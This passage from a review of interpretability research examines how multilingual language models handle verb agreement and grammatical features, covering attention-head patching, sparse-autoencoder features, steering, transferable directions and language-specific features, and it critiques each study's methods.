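The correlations average 0.59 overall, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so some pairs of languages match closely and others hardly at all. The correlations were lower and more variable under target-logit recovery, so languages share heads most clearly for the choice between two endings. Neither larger models nor instruction tuning consistently raised similarity. In one BLOOM model, similarity tended to rise during training, much like the overlap between languages' features in Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder study.

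Under target-logit recovery, the maps of languages with agreement resembled each other much more than they resembled those of languages without it. English was mixed, with maps closer to those of the inflecting languages for contrasts involving "he", where the English verb changes, than for other contrasts. This happened in all six models, most strongly in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM.

Gidi and colleagues take this as evidence that models reuse the same heads when languages require the same grammatical operation. Noise could also produce part of this pattern. If the right form is the same after both pronouns, patching may change its score very little, and a map of tiny effects won't correlate well with any other map. The languages without agreement had fairly low similarity even among themselves, which is odd because three of the four are closely related Scandinavian languages. Correlating each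 language's map with a second map made from different verbs in the same language would show how much of the difference is noise.

### What the shared heads attend to

A head could matter in two languages for different reasons, so Gidi and colleagues also examined where the 20 strongest heads attend when the model predicts the ending. They report the shares for the pronoun and for other tokens, which leaves the remainder for the infinitive:

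| Heads | Pronoun | Infinitive | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages with agreement, minimal-pair recovery | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.689 |
| Languages with agreement, target-logit recovery | 0.291 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
| Languages without agreement, target-logit recovery | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

The heads attend more to the pronoun where the verb's form depends on it, as expected if they retrieve the subject's person and number. For heads that ranked in the top 20 in two languages, the attention profiles in those languages had an average similarity of 0.928 under minimal-pair recovery and 0.926 under target-logit recovery.

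The correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because each profile has only three numbers and "other tokens" usually dominates. Even the profiles in the last two rows of the table, which are meant to show a contrast, have a correlation of about 0.97. Individual heads vary more than averages, so 0.93 may still mean something, but it should be compared with the correlations between different heads from the same top 20. "Other tokens" also covers everything from the first token to the word for "conjugation", so two heads with the same profile could be doing different things.

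The prompts also limit the results because they resemble grammar-book entries more than sentences, and a model may handle them partly by recalling conjugation tables. The subject is always a pronoun right before the verb, with no distractor, so the experiment doesn't test how a model finds the subject in a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet". Because of the second filter, it also doesn't show which heads are involved when a model gets the form wrong. As in Africa's GPT-2 study, the experiment tests only attention heads, so two languages could share the heads that fetch the subject's number and still use different neurons to turn it into a verb form.

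All the patching took place within one language. Transferring a head's output from a Spanish prompt to a Finnish one would have shown whether the head carries the same signal in both.

### Grammatical features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for SAE features shared across languages in Llama-3-8B, whose training text is over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They trained one Gated SAE for each model on the residual stream at layer 16, the middle of the model. A Gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active, so that the sparsity penalty doesn't shrink the values of active features.

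The SAEs were trained mostly on English text, but they worked fairly well on other languages. On a scale where 0 means all the activations are set to zero and 1 means the model is left unchanged, Llama's SAE scored 0.93 in English and French, 0.85 in Turkish and 0.81 in Chinese.

To find the features for number, gender, tense, case and other grammatical categories, they used sentences with grammatical labels in 23 languages:

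1. Add up the activations of all the tokens in a sentence.
2. For each language and category, train a probe on these sums to predict the grammatical label.
3. Estimate each feature's effect on the probe's output with integrated gradients, and keep the top 32.

Different languages shared up to 50% of their most influential features, measured as a fraction of all the features on either language's list. For two lists of 32, that means about 21 in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Overlap was greater for categories that more languages mark, such as number. For most categories, including past tense and the accusative case, several features were influential in nearly every language that has the category. The two models gave similar results, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training text to develop shared features.

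Ablating every feature listed for at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61% in Llama. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

This shows that the probes depend on shared features, but not that the model does. Summing over tokens also removes information about which word is plural. A probe can detect a plural noun somewhere in a sentence without identifying the subject, so these are features for grammatical number and not necessarily for agreement.

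The steering experiment tested the model's output. Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they fixed one shared feature at a high value. They then ran the finished translation through the model without the intervention and checked whether the probe's label had changed. Fixing a single feature was often enough to change number, tense or gender, but it didn't work for every category. The probe labels for categories they weren't targeting rarely changed.

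Since the researchers applied the probe to the translation in a fresh run, a new label means the words themselves had changed. But they had to tune the strength of the intervention for each category and language, and on ordinary sentences, some translations didn't change and others came out garbled. The same feature can therefore influence several languages, but the experiment doesn't show that a setting chosen in one will work in another.

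### Directions that transfer

The broadest test of transfer for agreement uses directions that Boguraev and colleagues found by distributed alignment search. Their number experiment covers 12 languages, including English, Dutch, Russian and Farsi, with phrases like "The man near the cabinet".

To check whether the directions merely linked translations, such as "is" and Italian "è", the researchers trained them on one verb, usually "to be", and tested them on another, usually "to have". The directions still transferred between languages. They had much less effect on two unrelated tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and predicting what follows "I know what she saw".

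Transfer depended more on grammatical similarity than on language family. Romance, Slavic and Germanic languages formed only loose groups. In mGPT, the one model whose training data the researchers could inspect, the amount of text in a language correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well its number direction transferred. When a language's direction worked well in other languages, their directions also tended to work well in that language (0.70). These languages were usually the ones most similar to the rest of the sample. With about a dozen languages, these correlations are only suggestive.

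Directions also transferred between languages with different scripts, so shared spelling can't fully explain the transfer. The sentences did make transfer easier, however, because they follow a template that puts the subject, preposition and distractor in the same order in every language, so the researchers could always intervene at the matching position. The method also doesn't show which heads or neurons write or read the direction it finds.

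Both this study and the neuron counts in Gemma-3-4B suggest that sharing increases with grammatical similarity. The two results support each other because they come from different models and methods, and only one depends on an intervention.

### Features for a single language

Models also have features that are active mainly in one language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for them in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B with translations of the same sentences into ten languages. They scored each feature s for each language ℓ by

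$$\nu_s^{\ell} = \mu_s^{\ell} - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{\ell' \neq \ell} \mu_s^{\ell'}$$

where μ is the feature's average activation in a language. Removing the top two features for a language raised the model's loss in that language far more than in the others. Yet the separation isn't complete. In six layers of Gemma-2-2B, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish. These features also respond to context. When a French noun ended a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature became more active on it and the French feature less active.

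*LangFIR* (2026), a later study of Llama 3.1 8B, found a similar pattern, with larger effects in later layers. English was the exception. Removing the model's English features barely changed the loss, possibly because they are mixed with its features for general concepts.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. Of about two million features, 540 were each specific to one language, and these were mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by at least nine languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. This fits the agreement circuit in Gemma 2B, where English and Spanish share an attention head but the last layer has neurons for verb forms in languages other than English.

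*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature that seems specific to a language may instead respond to its writing system, which may be true of some of these features. A feature for Thai or Korean would be especially hard to separate from one for the script.

These studies measured the loss on ordinary text, not the choice of a verb form, and their searches favour features that are active often. Andrylie and colleagues required a feature to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. A feature for Spanish plural verbs would be far too rare to qualify. The 540 features therefore don't show how many language-specific features a model uses for agreement.
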